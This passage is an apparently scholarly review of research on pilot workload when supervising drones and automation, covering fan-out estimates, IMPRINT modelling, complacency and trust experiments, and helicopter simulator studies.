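### The arithmetic of fan-out

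In the early 2000s, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed using two numbers to estimate how many robots one person could handle. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it.

Suppose a drone can search by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the pilot's attention. Once the pilot has dealt with it, there are 120 seconds before it needs anything more, which is enough time to deal with six other drones. Adding the first drone makes seven:

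fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Jacob Crandall, working with Goodrich and Olsen, extended the idea to mixed teams, where each drone's neglect time has to be long enough for the pilot to deal with all the others. If six of the seven drones in the example can still manage 120 seconds alone but the seventh can manage only 60, the team no longer works, because the pilot needs 120 seconds to deal with the other six. One drone that needs frequent attention can therefore limit the whole team, and averaging neglect times across the drones would hide this.

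Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the interaction time in the estimate. A drone may wait because the pilot is working out what it has been doing, is busy with another drone, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each 20-second interaction comes with 20 seconds of waiting, the estimate drops from seven drones to four (120 ÷ 40 + 1).

These formulas were meant for people whose only job is to supervise robots, whereas a fighter pilot also has to fly. Each drone in the first example has a 140-second cycle (120 seconds alone and 20 with the pilot). If flying takes half the pilot's time, 70 seconds of each cycle remain for drones. At 20 seconds per drone, that is enough for three and a half, so the number the pilot can supervise falls from seven to three. When waiting times are included, it falls from four to two.

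Even three drones may be too many for a pilot who also has to plan, because fan-out is the number of drones at which supervision uses up all the available time. In each 140-second cycle, flying takes 70 seconds and supervising three drones takes 60, which leaves ten seconds for planning. Supervising two drones would leave 30 seconds, and supervising one would leave 50.

### What combat does to the formula

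The simple formula works best when drones need attention one at a time, at regular intervals. In combat, one event can affect all of them at once. If a new missile battery switches on and each of seven drones needs 20 seconds of attention, the last will wait two minutes, even though the average demand over the mission might look manageable. The pilot may also be dodging the missiles, which leaves less time for the drones when they need more.

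Neglect time also depends on the drone's situation. A drone that can fly across empty sea for half an hour without instructions may need new ones every 40 seconds near an enemy fighter. If each interaction takes 20 seconds, a neglect time of 40 seconds gives a fan-out of three, even for someone with no other tasks. A company could quote a much higher fan-out for the same aircraft by measuring neglect time in transit.

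The drones in a formation also depend on one another. If the only jammer is shot down, the pilot may have to change the tasks of every other drone, which takes longer than seven separate check-ups because the new tasks have to fit together. The basic formula also allows no time for finding out which drone needs attention. A drone that is searching the wrong valley may not detect its error, so it may not alert the pilot.

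The result is therefore best read as an upper limit for particular drones in a particular phase of flight. It is more useful for showing what would raise that limit. In the earlier example, cutting the waiting time from 20 seconds to ten raises the fan-out from four to five, so a display that helps the pilot catch up quickly could raise the limit as much as a modest improvement in the drone's autonomy.

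### The limit of four

People often say that one person can control no more than four drones. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, take the figure from a 2017 review by Hocraffer and Nam and describe it as the most that an operator could "actively control" at once without long waits or a loss of situation awareness. The word "actively" limits the figure to operators who keep dealing with individual aircraft.

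Hartzler and colleagues tested people on both sides of this limit. Twenty-eight volunteers used four simulated drones in some missions and eight in others to find tornado survivors in Houston and bring them supplies. They set routes by placing waypoints on a map, and could accept or reject software suggestions, some of them deliberately bad. The volunteers did significantly worse with eight drones.

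This result is consistent with a limit somewhere between four and eight drones, but doesn't establish one. The missions with eight drones also had a search area almost twice as large, with more and bigger no-fly zones, so the number of drones was not the only difference. No missions used five or six drones. The volunteers also sat at a computer with no aircraft of their own to fly, which would tend to make the result too optimistic for a fighter pilot.

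The limit also depends on the mission. In Schneider and McGrogan's 2011 computer model of Predator drones, pilots with one or two aircraft had little to do in quiet periods. Workload built up quickly with three or more, and a single pilot could not manage them once the situation became dynamic. In field exercises, however, one person has directed swarms of around 100 robots. Someone who gives a single order to a group of 20 has fewer things to keep track of than someone who gives separate orders to five drones. Four is a reasonable warning for people who command each drone separately, but it is not a fixed maximum.

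### Simulating a mission task by task

Computer models can address one of fan-out's main weaknesses by simulating demands that arrive at the same time. US military studies usually use IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, which came out in 1995 with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory.

An analyst starts by listing every task in the mission, who does it, how long it takes and what has to happen before it can begin. Experts then rate how much each task demands of seven channels: sight, hearing, thinking, speech, touch, fine hand movements and larger body movements. Each rating can go up to seven. Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, gives a spoken order to attack a target 4.3 for hearing, 4.6 for thinking and 2 for speech, or 10.9 in total. Watching the drone carry out the order gets 6.8 for thinking and 4 for sight.

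The program then runs the mission hundreds of times. In each run, it randomly draws the lengths of many tasks and the outcomes of events such as missile shots from ranges the analyst has set, so the tasks overlap in different ways. It combines the ratings of all the tasks under way at each moment and plots the result as a curve. The analyst can see, for instance, that the pilot was overloaded in the fourth minute and look up which tasks caused it.

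Analysts usually treat a score of 60 as the start of overload. This makes results easy to report, but the number is a convention. Wickens lists the lack of a single scale for drawing such a "red line" among the field's unsolved problems. A score of 61 should worry designers more than a score of 47, but it doesn't mean a real pilot would start to drop tasks at that moment.

### Nine pilots with three drones each

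Andrews, then a student at the Air Force Institute of Technology, used IMPRINT to model a fighter pilot directing drones. Her data came from an earlier Air Force study, Autonomy for Air Combat Missions (ATACM), in which nine former military pilots each flew four missions in a simulated cockpit. Each pilot directed three drones by voice against four enemy aircraft while also flying and fighting in their own aircraft. They had ten minutes before a friendly bomber arrived and became a target.

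Andrews counted 535 orders from pilots in the study's videos. Spread over all 36 missions, which averaged about eight and a half minutes, that is roughly one every 35 seconds. Almost half told a drone to attack a target, but more than a third were basic steering instructions such as a heading, speed or waypoint, even though the drones accepted goals. Pilots had to repeat about one order in eight.

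*Reshaping Airpower* (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020) compared this mission with one in which the pilot fought the same four enemies without drones. Average workload was about a quarter higher with the drones (42.3 versus 33.8). In the paper's sample run, workload peaked at 61 with drones and 47 without. It passed 60 twice, both times after a radio call arrived while the pilot was already busy.

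Andrews and colleagues concluded that the extra work was probably worth it and would be manageable if someone or something took over part of the radio traffic. With drones, an average of 1.6 of the four enemies survived, compared with 3.8 when the pilot fought alone. But a lone pilot against four enemies is a weak baseline. In the data behind the model, drones destroyed the enemy in 55% of encounters, compared with only 11% for pilots, so the drones would have improved the result even if directing them had exhausted the pilot.

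Andrews then varied what the pilot and the drones did:

| Pilot's role | Average workload | Enemies surviving, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Fights alone | 33.8 | 3.8 |
| Fights and steers three drones | 43.2 | 2.5 |
| Fights and gives them general directions, such as whom to intercept | 42.7 | 1.8 |
| Fights and orders them to attack | 42.2 | 1.4 |
| Stays out of the fight and directs them with a mix of orders | 19.8 | 1.9 |

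Giving the drones more autonomy made them much more effective but hardly changed the pilot's workload, even though Andrews assumed that steering a drone into an attack took 40 seconds of instructions and ordering it to attack took only five. Monitoring seems to be the reason. In the model, the pilot supervised a drone for about 100 seconds on average after ordering it to attack, and this took as much thought as supervising a drone that was following a heading. A pilot who only glanced at the drones would have had a much lower workload score. The small difference in workload therefore depends on an assumption about how closely pilots will watch the drones, which is one of the main things in dispute.

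The last row is the only one in which drones reduced workload below that of a pilot alone. Andrews got this result by leaving the pilot's own fighting out of the model. The result supports the idea that someone commanding from a distance could have capacity left for planning, and it applies better to a mission commander in a supporting aircraft than to a fighter pilot in battle.

The model reproduced the simulator missions fairly well. Its figures for surviving drones differed from the simulator's by 1% on average, and those for surviving enemies by just under 6%. Its missions lasted 9.4 minutes, compared with 8.6 in the simulator. However, Andrews had taken the durations and the odds of success from the same missions, so the model should have matched them reasonably well. She also had no good test of the model's workload scores. The pilots had filled in NASA-TLX questionnaires, but all of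 them had flown with three drones, so she could not check whether the model's scores and the pilots' ratings changed together across conditions. The workload ratings in the model came from experts who had developed and used the simulator.

Real missions would probably be harder, because Andrews and colleagues left out emergencies, the strain of hard turns and some of the looking around that pilots do to maintain situation awareness. They also gave every pilot the same ability and the same strategy of sending the drones ahead, which omits useful variation in how people work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a recent successor to *Ironies of Automation*, argues that engineers wrongly treat such variation as a fault, when training, procedures and automation all depend on it. For example, a good pilot might avoid the workload peak that the model predicts by ignoring a radio call until after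 launching the missile.

### Handing the radio to a machine

The trouble with radio calls in the fighter model helped inspire a study at the Naval Postgraduate School. *Using Modeling to Predict the Effects of Automation* (Abreu, Girton and colleagues, 2022) simulated a medical evacuation flight in a Black Hawk helicopter. The simulation included no drones, but the crew had to follow several radio channels while flying, navigating and talking to each other. Six army pilots described the tasks and rated how demanding they were.

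The researchers ran the flight 50 times and counted how often workload went above 60. They then gave six communication jobs to an imagined AI, including listening to the radio channels, choosing a channel, adjusting the volume and sending text messages. For each job the AI took over, they gave the crew the new job of monitoring the AI. The number of spikes above 60 fell by 56% for the pilot, 14% for the copilot and 28% for the crew overall.

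This is some of the better modelling evidence for proponents, because the AI still reduces workload after the effort of supervising it is counted. The details also support the critics. Monitoring the AI became the most frequent contributor to the pilot's remaining workload spikes. Almost all of the improvement came from automating the listening, which is continuous. Automating short jobs, such as selecting a channel, left the copilot with about as many spikes as before, apparently because checking the machine took as much effort as doing the job.

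The results also depend heavily on how the software scores conflicts between simultaneous tasks. At one moment the copilot was managing fuel, monitoring the radios and speaking to the pilot. The ratings for these three tasks add up to 22, but the software scored the combination at 86. Most of the difference presumably came from the penalty for tasks that compete for the same channel. Small errors in the ratings or the penalties could therefore change whether many moments exceed the workload threshold. Abreu and colleagues found that their six pilots disagreed about the ratings more than expected. Their model also covered only the easiest part of the flight, between take-off and landing.

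They say that the freed capacity "can now be shifted to other tasks", which may be true, but the simulation didn't test it. The crew had no harder problem to work on, and a fall in the number of spikes doesn't show whether the quiet periods between them became long enough to use.

### The cost of changing hands

Each time adaptive automation takes over a task or hands it back, the operator has to notice and understand the change. Rowan (2023), also at the Naval Postgraduate School, studied this in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, using IMPRINT models and three experiments with 40 people each.

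The participants used a NASA computer test that imitates some of a pilot's work. They kept a moving marker on target with a joystick, watched gauges, managed fuel and answered radio calls. In the third experiment, the computer took over the joystick task or handed it back at fixed times during a 20-minute run. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated their workload at 37 with automatic tracking and 51 without it.

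However, workload rose briefly around each change. Participants' pupils were wider in the 30 seconds after a change than in the 30 seconds before it, but the difference had faded by 60 seconds. Fifteen of the 40 did not immediately notice that automatic tracking was on, although the researchers had added training on the changes and the system gave six cues. Some people may have briefly kept doing a task that the computer had already taken over.

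Performance did not measurably fall at the switches. The participants may have compensated by trying harder, or the test may have missed brief lapses because it averaged scores over five seconds. The switches came at fixed times, so the experiment did not test what happens when a system steps in because someone is overloaded. That could be worse, since the extra load would come when the person was least able to handle it. Thirty seconds is also longer than a whole interaction with a drone in the fan-out example, so a system that switched often could use up much of the time it was meant to save.

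Rowan's first models did not include any workload from these changes. He added it after seeing the experimental results, and the predicted average workload for a run rose by one to two points. An analyst can model a source of workload only after thinking of it or seeing it in real people, which limits how far anyone can trust simulations of drones that pilots have barely begun to use.

IMPRINT is still a cheap way to estimate, before anyone builds a cockpit, when workload is likely to peak and which tasks to move away from those peaks. It models planning much more crudely. In Andrews's model, planning for three drones is a task with a workload of 11.8, slightly more than planning for two, but the model doesn't represent what the pilot plans. When a drone meets an enemy, the software draws the result from fixed odds, so having more time to think would not help a pilot win more of these encounters.

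## Laboratory tests of automation, workload and complacency

To build the model, Andrews had to assume how closely pilots watch a drone after giving it an order. Psychologists can observe this kind of behaviour directly by giving people automation on a computer and recording what they check and what they miss. Most of these experiments involve no drones and test a simpler version of the proponents' claim, in which a machine takes over one of several tasks a person would otherwise do by hand.

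### Four tasks on one screen

Rowan's experiments used NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer test that many researchers use to imitate how a pilot's tasks compete for attention. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory has its own version, which Vogl and colleagues describe in detail.

Participants do four tasks at once. When one of four lights comes on, they have five seconds to press the matching button on a joystick. They retune a radio when they hear a message for their own call sign and ignore messages for anyone else. They use the joystick to keep a drifting circle on a square target. They also use a mouse to switch pumps on and off, keeping two draining fuel tanks near a set level, and some of the pumps fail during the task.

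The computer scores each task. Researchers can make any task harder, automate it or return it to the participant, and they can set how often the automation makes mistakes. In a real aircraft, they could not arrange for 24 pilots to meet the same failure at the same moment. However, the tasks are much simpler than a pilot's. Only the fuel task, in which participants have to find another way to move the fuel when a pump fails, involves anything like planning.

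### Steady automation and missed failures

The founding experiment on complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), used a flight simulation of this kind on a PC. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

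For some participants, the automation caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, which was high for some and low for others. For another group, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied. Constant reliability seems to have made them less watchful, even when that reliability was low.

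Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people who had nothing to do except monitor the system. They caught failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. So the failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other tasks. A busy person saves attention by looking less often at something that behaves predictably. A fighter pilot directing drones is always busy, and the more consistently the drones behave in training, the more tempted the pilot will be to stop checking them.

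*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It similarly concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. People with an imperfect decision aid made errors of omission, failing to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, following bad advice. Researchers have since given wrong recommendations to pilots in a simulated fighter cockpit. The review's conclusions raise doubts about Kendall's proposal to let AI make more decisions after operators have had a lot of practice. Practice may still teach pilots where the software is weak, but it is unlikely to keep them checking it.

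### Better in routine, worse in failure

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis to see what happens as automation does more of a job. For example, the degree of automation is low when software only points out a possible radar, and high when it identifies the radar, chooses a weapon and fires it. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether people's results rose or fell as automation increased.

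More automation generally improved performance while it worked. When it failed and people had to take over, those who had relied on more automation generally did worse. The researchers compared this to felling trees, since a taller tree has farther to fall. Situation awareness also tended to decline with more automation.

The results for workload were weaker. In twelve of the experiments, participants rated their own workload. More automation lowered the ratings in six, made no clear difference in four, and raised them in two. This moderately supports the proponents' claim, but only while the automation is working.

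The trade-off was steepest when automation went beyond analysing information and chose the action. People who still choose the action have to keep up with the situation, which probably helps them when the automation fails. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a test with simulated weapons in which, under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target but the participant controlled the weapon release. Participants made the most tracking errors without automation, but they responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. These results favour leaving the decision to fire with the pilot on performance grounds, apart from any legal or moral reasons.

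It is less clear that the meta-analysis applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four show little of the trade-off. In one, with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes in the meta-analysis. In another, with airline pilots, more automation improved routine performance, but the experiment provided no data on the other outcomes. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, more automation improved awareness and left performance and workload unchanged.

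They conclude that designers of complex systems shouldn't rely on this model. They are right that it has little support from experiments with professionals, but four experiments are too few to show that professionals are immune. The method counted only statistically significant differences, so a real but modest effect in a small group of pilots would have been counted as no effect. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the model, which Wickens helped to develop. He argues that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others can answer some of the doubts about its use in design.

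### Seventeen Army aviators

The Army laboratory has run some of the most relevant recent tests, because its participants are professional pilots. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave the battery to 17 military aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. Each did four trials of about five minutes. They could switch on automation for any of the four tasks at any time, and the software suggested doing so when their performance on a task dipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

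Aviators who used more automation scored higher on the task, by 1.06 points for every additional 10% of the time that automation was on (p < .001). But the workload ratings they entered during the trials showed practically no relationship with how much automation they used (p = .957).

The rise in scores is less impressive than it seems, because the score for an automated task partly reflects the automation's performance. If an aviator scores 70 on a task and the automation scores 80, leaving the automation on for an extra tenth of the time raises the score by one point, even if the aviator does nothing useful during that time.

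Ranes and colleagues also asked aviators how much they trusted automation in general and, after each trial, this system in particular. Neither answer predicted how much they used the system. Asking pilots whether they trust a new drone may therefore be a poor way to judge it, since those who praise it may still do its work themselves and sceptics may rely on it heavily once they are busy.

The aviators also used the 70% automation about as much as the 90% automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both may have seemed good enough. Five minutes may have been too short to notice the difference. Wilson, Long and colleagues had a similar problem in an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They gave 22 drone operators a target-finding aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate, hoping to create clearly different levels of trust in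 the two groups, but did not get the difference they expected. Both studies were small and could have missed a modest effect. Still, calibrated trust requires people to notice how reliable a system is, and the difference between one false target in ten and three in ten matters a great deal when somebody is about to fire a missile.

The type of task influenced aviators' decisions to automate more than trust did. Across 68 trials, they chose to automate the fuel task in 59, tracking in 51, the radio in 25 and the lights in 24. They were more likely to accept the software's suggestions when their workload was high. They tended to keep using automation more when they had switched it on unprompted than when they had followed a suggestion.

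### Why the work may not feel lighter

Ranes and colleagues think that the aviators kept watching the automation after switching it on, and so swapped some manual work for supervision. This explanation fits Bainbridge's argument and the model of the Black Hawk crew, in which monitoring the AI cancelled much of the benefit of automating short jobs. It remains a guess in this study, because the researchers recorded eye movements but left them out of the analysis.

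Alternatively, the automation may have helped in a way the study couldn't detect. Aviators accepted more help when they were busier. If the help then reduced their workload, the two effects could have cancelled each other out. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed trials without automation, but automation was always available in this study. Rowan compared trials with and without automation in the same type of test and found that automatic tracking lowered participants' workload ratings.

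People may also use the attention they save on the tasks they still do by hand, and so perform better while feeling just as busy. The lower tracking errors in the weapon-release test are consistent with this, since participants could attend more to tracking once the computer was handling the targets. Proponents could count this as a success, because the automation did free some capacity. But the battery always includes another light or radio call to deal with. A fighter pilot in combat also has urgent small tasks waiting, and will have time to plan only by leaving some of them undone.

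A workload rating doesn't show whether an aviator is using the attention freed by automation well or using it to watch the machine. Separate scores for the tasks that people kept doing by hand would help, as would a second-task test. Research on cars has produced a similar puzzle. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found driving with partial automation imposed about as much workload as driving by hand.

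### Should the automation explain itself?

If supervision takes up much of the time that automation saves, better displays might recover some of it. When a drone turns away unexpectedly, the pilot has to work out why. A display that gives the reason would save that effort, help the pilot predict what the drone will do next and show when its decisions are less reliable. Researchers have recommended this kind of transparency since the 1970s. Vogl and colleagues cite work from the 1990s finding that it supports perception, comprehension and foresight. In their earlier literature review, the most consistent recommendations were to make automation transparent and to let the operator control when tasks pass between human and machine.

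The researchers tested both ideas on 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The software estimated workload with IMPRINT scores and acted when the estimate was too high or too low. In half of the ten-minute sessions, it suggested automating a task or returning one to manual control, and the aviator decided. In the other half, it made the change without the aviator's approval. In half of the sessions, aviators also saw a panel with their estimated workload and the limits that would trigger a change, and could adjust some of the system's settings. In the rest, they saw only the automation switches. The automation scored about 80% on most tasks, slightly better than a novice.

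Vogl and colleagues expected the panel to reduce workload, but concluded that it increased workload (p = .002). They found that letting aviators decide improved trust (p = .002) and situation awareness (p < .001). They therefore recommend hiding explanations during demanding phases of flight and asking the pilot before transferring tasks.

The evidence that the panel raised workload is weaker than the p-value suggests. It comes from a statistical composite of ten measures, including task scores and body signals. The aviators did not report feeling more loaded, either on NASA-TLX or when asked during the task. Of the ten measures, only multitasking efficiency and the score for the light task differed clearly with the panel. The averages for some of the main measures were:

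| Measure | No panel, software decides | No panel, aviator decides | Panel, software decides | Panel, aviator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rating during the task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Light task score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
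| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Foresight (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel worsened multitasking, monitoring of the lights and foresight, but their averages show all three improving with the panel. This contradiction makes the experiment poor evidence that transparency adds to workload. The experiment does suggest that the panel reduced comprehension, especially when the software made changes without approval.

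The case for letting pilots control changes in automation is stronger, although it also has problems. Aviators scored much better on the radio task and on comprehension questions when they had this control. But one sample comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people are likely to remember switches they pressed themselves. When in control, aviators did slightly worse on questions about what was currently on the screen. Overall workload did not differ clearly (p = .205), perhaps because each suggestion required a decision.

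The evidence for improved trust came mostly from where aviators looked. Their answers to the trust questionnaire barely changed, but those who had themselves handed the fuel task to the automation spent less time looking at that task. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. It could equally be the start of complacency, since the automation was far from perfect and someone had to catch its mistakes. The researchers could have distinguished the two by checking whether aviators who looked less also missed more failures.

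In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed people 90-second videos of four drones searching for a person. The videos included explanations of changes in the drones' behaviour, such as flying lower because of mist. When a single drone correctly reported mist, everyone understood what it was doing and why. When two drones reported events at the same time, 64% of the online volunteers followed both events if the explanations were brief, compared with 48% if they were detailed.

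Each volunteer saw only one video, so about 16 people watched each one and the difference amounts to two or three people. Median workload ratings were similar for brief and detailed explanations, at 86 and 84.5 out of 100. With only one event to follow, the medians were 66 and 72.5. The number of simultaneous events seems to have affected these viewers' workload more than the length of the explanations did.

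The explanations did not stop people from believing mistakes. In one video, a drone misidentified an object on the ground as a person and began tracking it, and five of seven people with drone experience accepted this. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations made automation bias worse. They may be right, since a reason can make a wrong claim more convincing, but every video included explanations, so the study had no comparison without them. A different type of message worked well. When a drone had a mechanical failure, its display blinked and showed a request for manual control, and all but one of the experienced viewers noticed.

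These results are easier to reconcile if transparency means giving pilots information they would otherwise have to look for. A drone that reports "turning back, low fuel" saves the pilot from checking its position and fuel. The panel in the Army experiment mostly showed how the software assessed the aviator's workload, which was little help in retuning a radio or moving fuel. A short message next to the drone on the display, with details available on request, would keep much of the benefit without filling the screen. Penney has a similar idea, in which a drone replies "unable" and briefly explains why. Such messages would not solve the problem of false detections, because pilots need to see the image as well as the drone's interpretation of it.

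### What desktop tests leave out

In the battery, automation removes a task that the participant already had, whereas drones add new tasks. The experiments are therefore a better guide to automating parts of the pilot's own aircraft, such as the radios, than to the workload of directing a formation. If automation provides little relief even when it only removes work, a system that also adds work seems unlikely to provide much.

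The Army's trials were also short, lasting five or ten minutes, while complacency in the 1993 experiment took about 20 minutes to appear. Aviators who checked the automation carefully for five minutes might have become less careful by the second hour of a patrol. But they were also new to this automation, and might have found it less work once they were used to it.

Participants in the laboratory task battery face no physical danger. They lose a few points for missing a light, whereas automation failures in service have included Patriot missile systems attacking friendly forces. Danger might make pilots check a drone more carefully, or it might focus their attention on their own survival and leave the drone unmonitored. The task battery also lacks heat, noise and hard manoeuvres.

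The battery has no enemy, so it doesn't test tactics either. Its pumps fail at times set in a file, whereas an opponent would try to cause failures when the pilot is busiest and might feed the drones false targets. The four tasks are also largely independent, so a pump failure doesn't change what the participant should do with the radio. In combat, losing a jammer could change the whole attack.

The battery involves almost no planning. People score well by responding quickly and keeping things steady, and they would lose points if they stopped for a minute to think ahead. Even the fuel task requires only a few seconds of thought about which pumps to use. Yet when the 17 aviators could choose which tasks to automate, they chose the fuel task most often. Ranes and colleagues attribute this to the constant attention it needs, and they may be right. But complex mission planning also needs sustained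 attention, so pilots who can automate whatever they like may hand over some of the planning along with the routine work.

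## Helicopter simulator studies

Helicopter simulators supply much of what the desktop tests lack. Professional crews fly in a realistic cockpit against simulated enemies while also directing drones. They work in pairs, so a task that one person gives up may just pass to the other.

### Ten Apache pilots and one drone

Durbin and Hicks put ten Apache pilots in a simulator set in Afghanistan in the summer of 2007 for the US Army Research Laboratory. After two days of training, the pilots flew missions escorting an air assault. The copilot-gunner in the front seat could take up to level 4 control of a drone, which includes steering it. An operator at a separate desk flew the drone the rest of the time and talked to the crew by intercom.

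After each mission, both crew members gave Bedford ratings for about thirty tasks. They also estimated what the ratings would have been on a similar mission without a drone. The researchers ran only one mission without a drone, so the "no drone" figures below are mostly the pilots' estimates. Ratings for single tasks are rounded to whole numbers.

| Task | Gunner, drone | Gunner, no drone | Back-seat pilot, drone | Back-seat pilot, no drone |
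|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting targets | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Engaging targets | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Radio communications | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Low-level flight | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Evasive manoeuvres | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Handling a change of mission | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of all tasks | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

All four averages are well below the Army's limit of 6 and its goal of 5. But two senior Apache pilots who watched every mission gave higher ratings, averaging 4.9 for the gunner and 4.3 for the back-seat pilot. Durbin and Hicks note that expert observers usually rate workload higher than crews do, probably because they can see threats and mistakes that the crew misses. By the experts' ratings, the gunner's workload barely met the goal, which leaves little spare capacity for complex planning.

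Pilots said that managing an extra sensor increased their overall workload, but the gunners' average workload rating was significantly lower with the drone than without it (p = .006). The average probably fell because the researchers combined ratings of separate tasks. If a gunner has ten tasks rated 3 and gains two more rated 2, the average falls to about 2.8 even though there is more to do. When pilots rated the escort mission as a whole, the rounded average was 3 in both seats, with or without the drone. The ratings therefore neither confirm nor rule out that the drone added to total workload, and the evidence that it did comes from the pilots' comments.

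The other half of the finding, that the drone made targets easier to find and engage, has firmer support because it appears in both the comments and the ratings. The drone's camera looked down on the battlefield at a steeper angle than the helicopter's own sight. Crews also saw targets from farther away, so they had more time to deal with them. One gunner described "more steps and tasks to complete, yet more time and safer distance". This extra time is the study's best evidence of freed capacity, but it came from a better view rather than from AI. The gunners operated the camera and its laser themselves.

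### What the gunners looked at, and what they dropped

According to the eye tracker, the gunners spent 49% of their time during drone missions looking at the drone's video, 19% at the map, 14% at the display for the helicopter's own sight and 6% outside. In the one mission without a drone, the gunner spent 78% of the time looking at the sight's display and 2% outside. So the drone's video mostly replaced the helicopter's own sight. Four in five gunners thought the drone kept their eyes inside the cockpit more, but gunners on this type of mission rarely look outside anyway.

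The gunners were rarely so busy that they had to ask the back-seat pilot for help, but they did drop tasks. Some missed radio calls, let their own sight drift until it reached its limit, or asked for level 4 control and never took it. One crew took control of the drone without knowing which flight mode it was in.

Crews made more serious mistakes when firing missiles at targets marked by the drone's laser. The helicopter has to be within certain angles and distances of the drone and the target, so crews must keep track of three positions at once. They fired several missiles from outside these limits, and some crews flew close to or directly over the enemy. Durbin and Hicks attributed these mistakes to the crews' inexperience with the drone and a lack of cues on the displays. The experts still judged all ten missions successful.

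Eight in ten gunners rated their awareness of enemy positions as very high, but none gave that rating to their awareness of their own aircraft's systems, such as fuel. The Army's aeromedical laboratory later warned about this gap. The drone may not have caused it, because the pilots did not answer these detailed questions for missions without a drone. Crews that flew over targets they thought they had located may also have been less aware than they felt.

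### How work moves between the seats

In the table, the back-seat pilot's ratings for radio work and low-level flight each rise from 2 to 3 when there is a drone. The rating for evasive manoeuvres rises from 4 to 5, the highest in either seat. Differences this small between rounded averages from ten people would mean little by themselves, and some of the back-seat pilot's other ratings fell. But in their comments, back-seat pilots also described taking on extra work, including radio calls, watching the airspace, helping to find targets and checking that the gunner was not overloaded. One wrote that he made himself look outside because the gunner was spending more time looking inside.

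Eight in ten back-seat pilots said drone missions required more coordination within the crew. Among gunners, half said they required more and three in ten said less. Those who found coordination easier said both crew members could see the same picture, so they had less to explain. The person receiving the help may more easily overlook the work of coordination.

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich, a German armed forces university, have studied this change of roles in a transport helicopter. Brand and Schulte (2021) explain in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* that the commander normally plans the mission and shares the radio and aircraft systems with the pilot flying. In their design, the commander also sends several drones ahead to scout the route and has to keep track of events in several places at once. This leaves the commander less attention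 for the helicopter, so the pilot flying does more of the work of running it.

The commander can now see the route before the helicopter flies it, which should help with planning, but must also assign scouting tasks and interpret the results. The commander can do this only because someone else is flying, unlike in a single-seat fighter.

### An assistant that predicts overload

The Munich group uses AI in two places. Software on each drone accepts tasks such as scouting a stretch of route. A second program, the associate system, acts as an artificial third crew member, following the mission and stepping in when the humans are about to miss something.

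The associate starts with a detailed list of every task the crew may have to do, including how long each takes, what must come before it and which mental resources it needs. It then uses the mission plan to work out the small tasks needed at each stage. Entering the area of operations, for example, involves about a dozen.

The program then infers what the crew members are doing from where they look, which controls they touch and what they say. If a planned task is overdue, the program treats it as neglected. It also runs the plan forward to predict when tasks will pile up. To estimate workload, it sums the demands of simultaneous tasks on eight mental resources and adds a conflict penalty taken from multiple resource theory. As with IMPRINT, this method identifies which tasks cause a peak in workload.

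A neglected task, a predicted peak or a sudden event such as a new threat can prompt the associate to consider stepping in. It first checks whether the crew is already dealing with the problem, and if so it stays out of the way. Otherwise it estimates whether the crew could handle the problem on top of its current work, and chooses one of three responses:

1. If the crew has enough capacity, the associate directs attention to the problem with a message and highlights on the display.
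2. If the extra task would overload the crew, it makes the work easier, for instance by offering a solution that the pilot can accept with one button, or by automating more of the task.
3. If the crew cannot cope and the danger is high, it does the task itself and announces this aloud.

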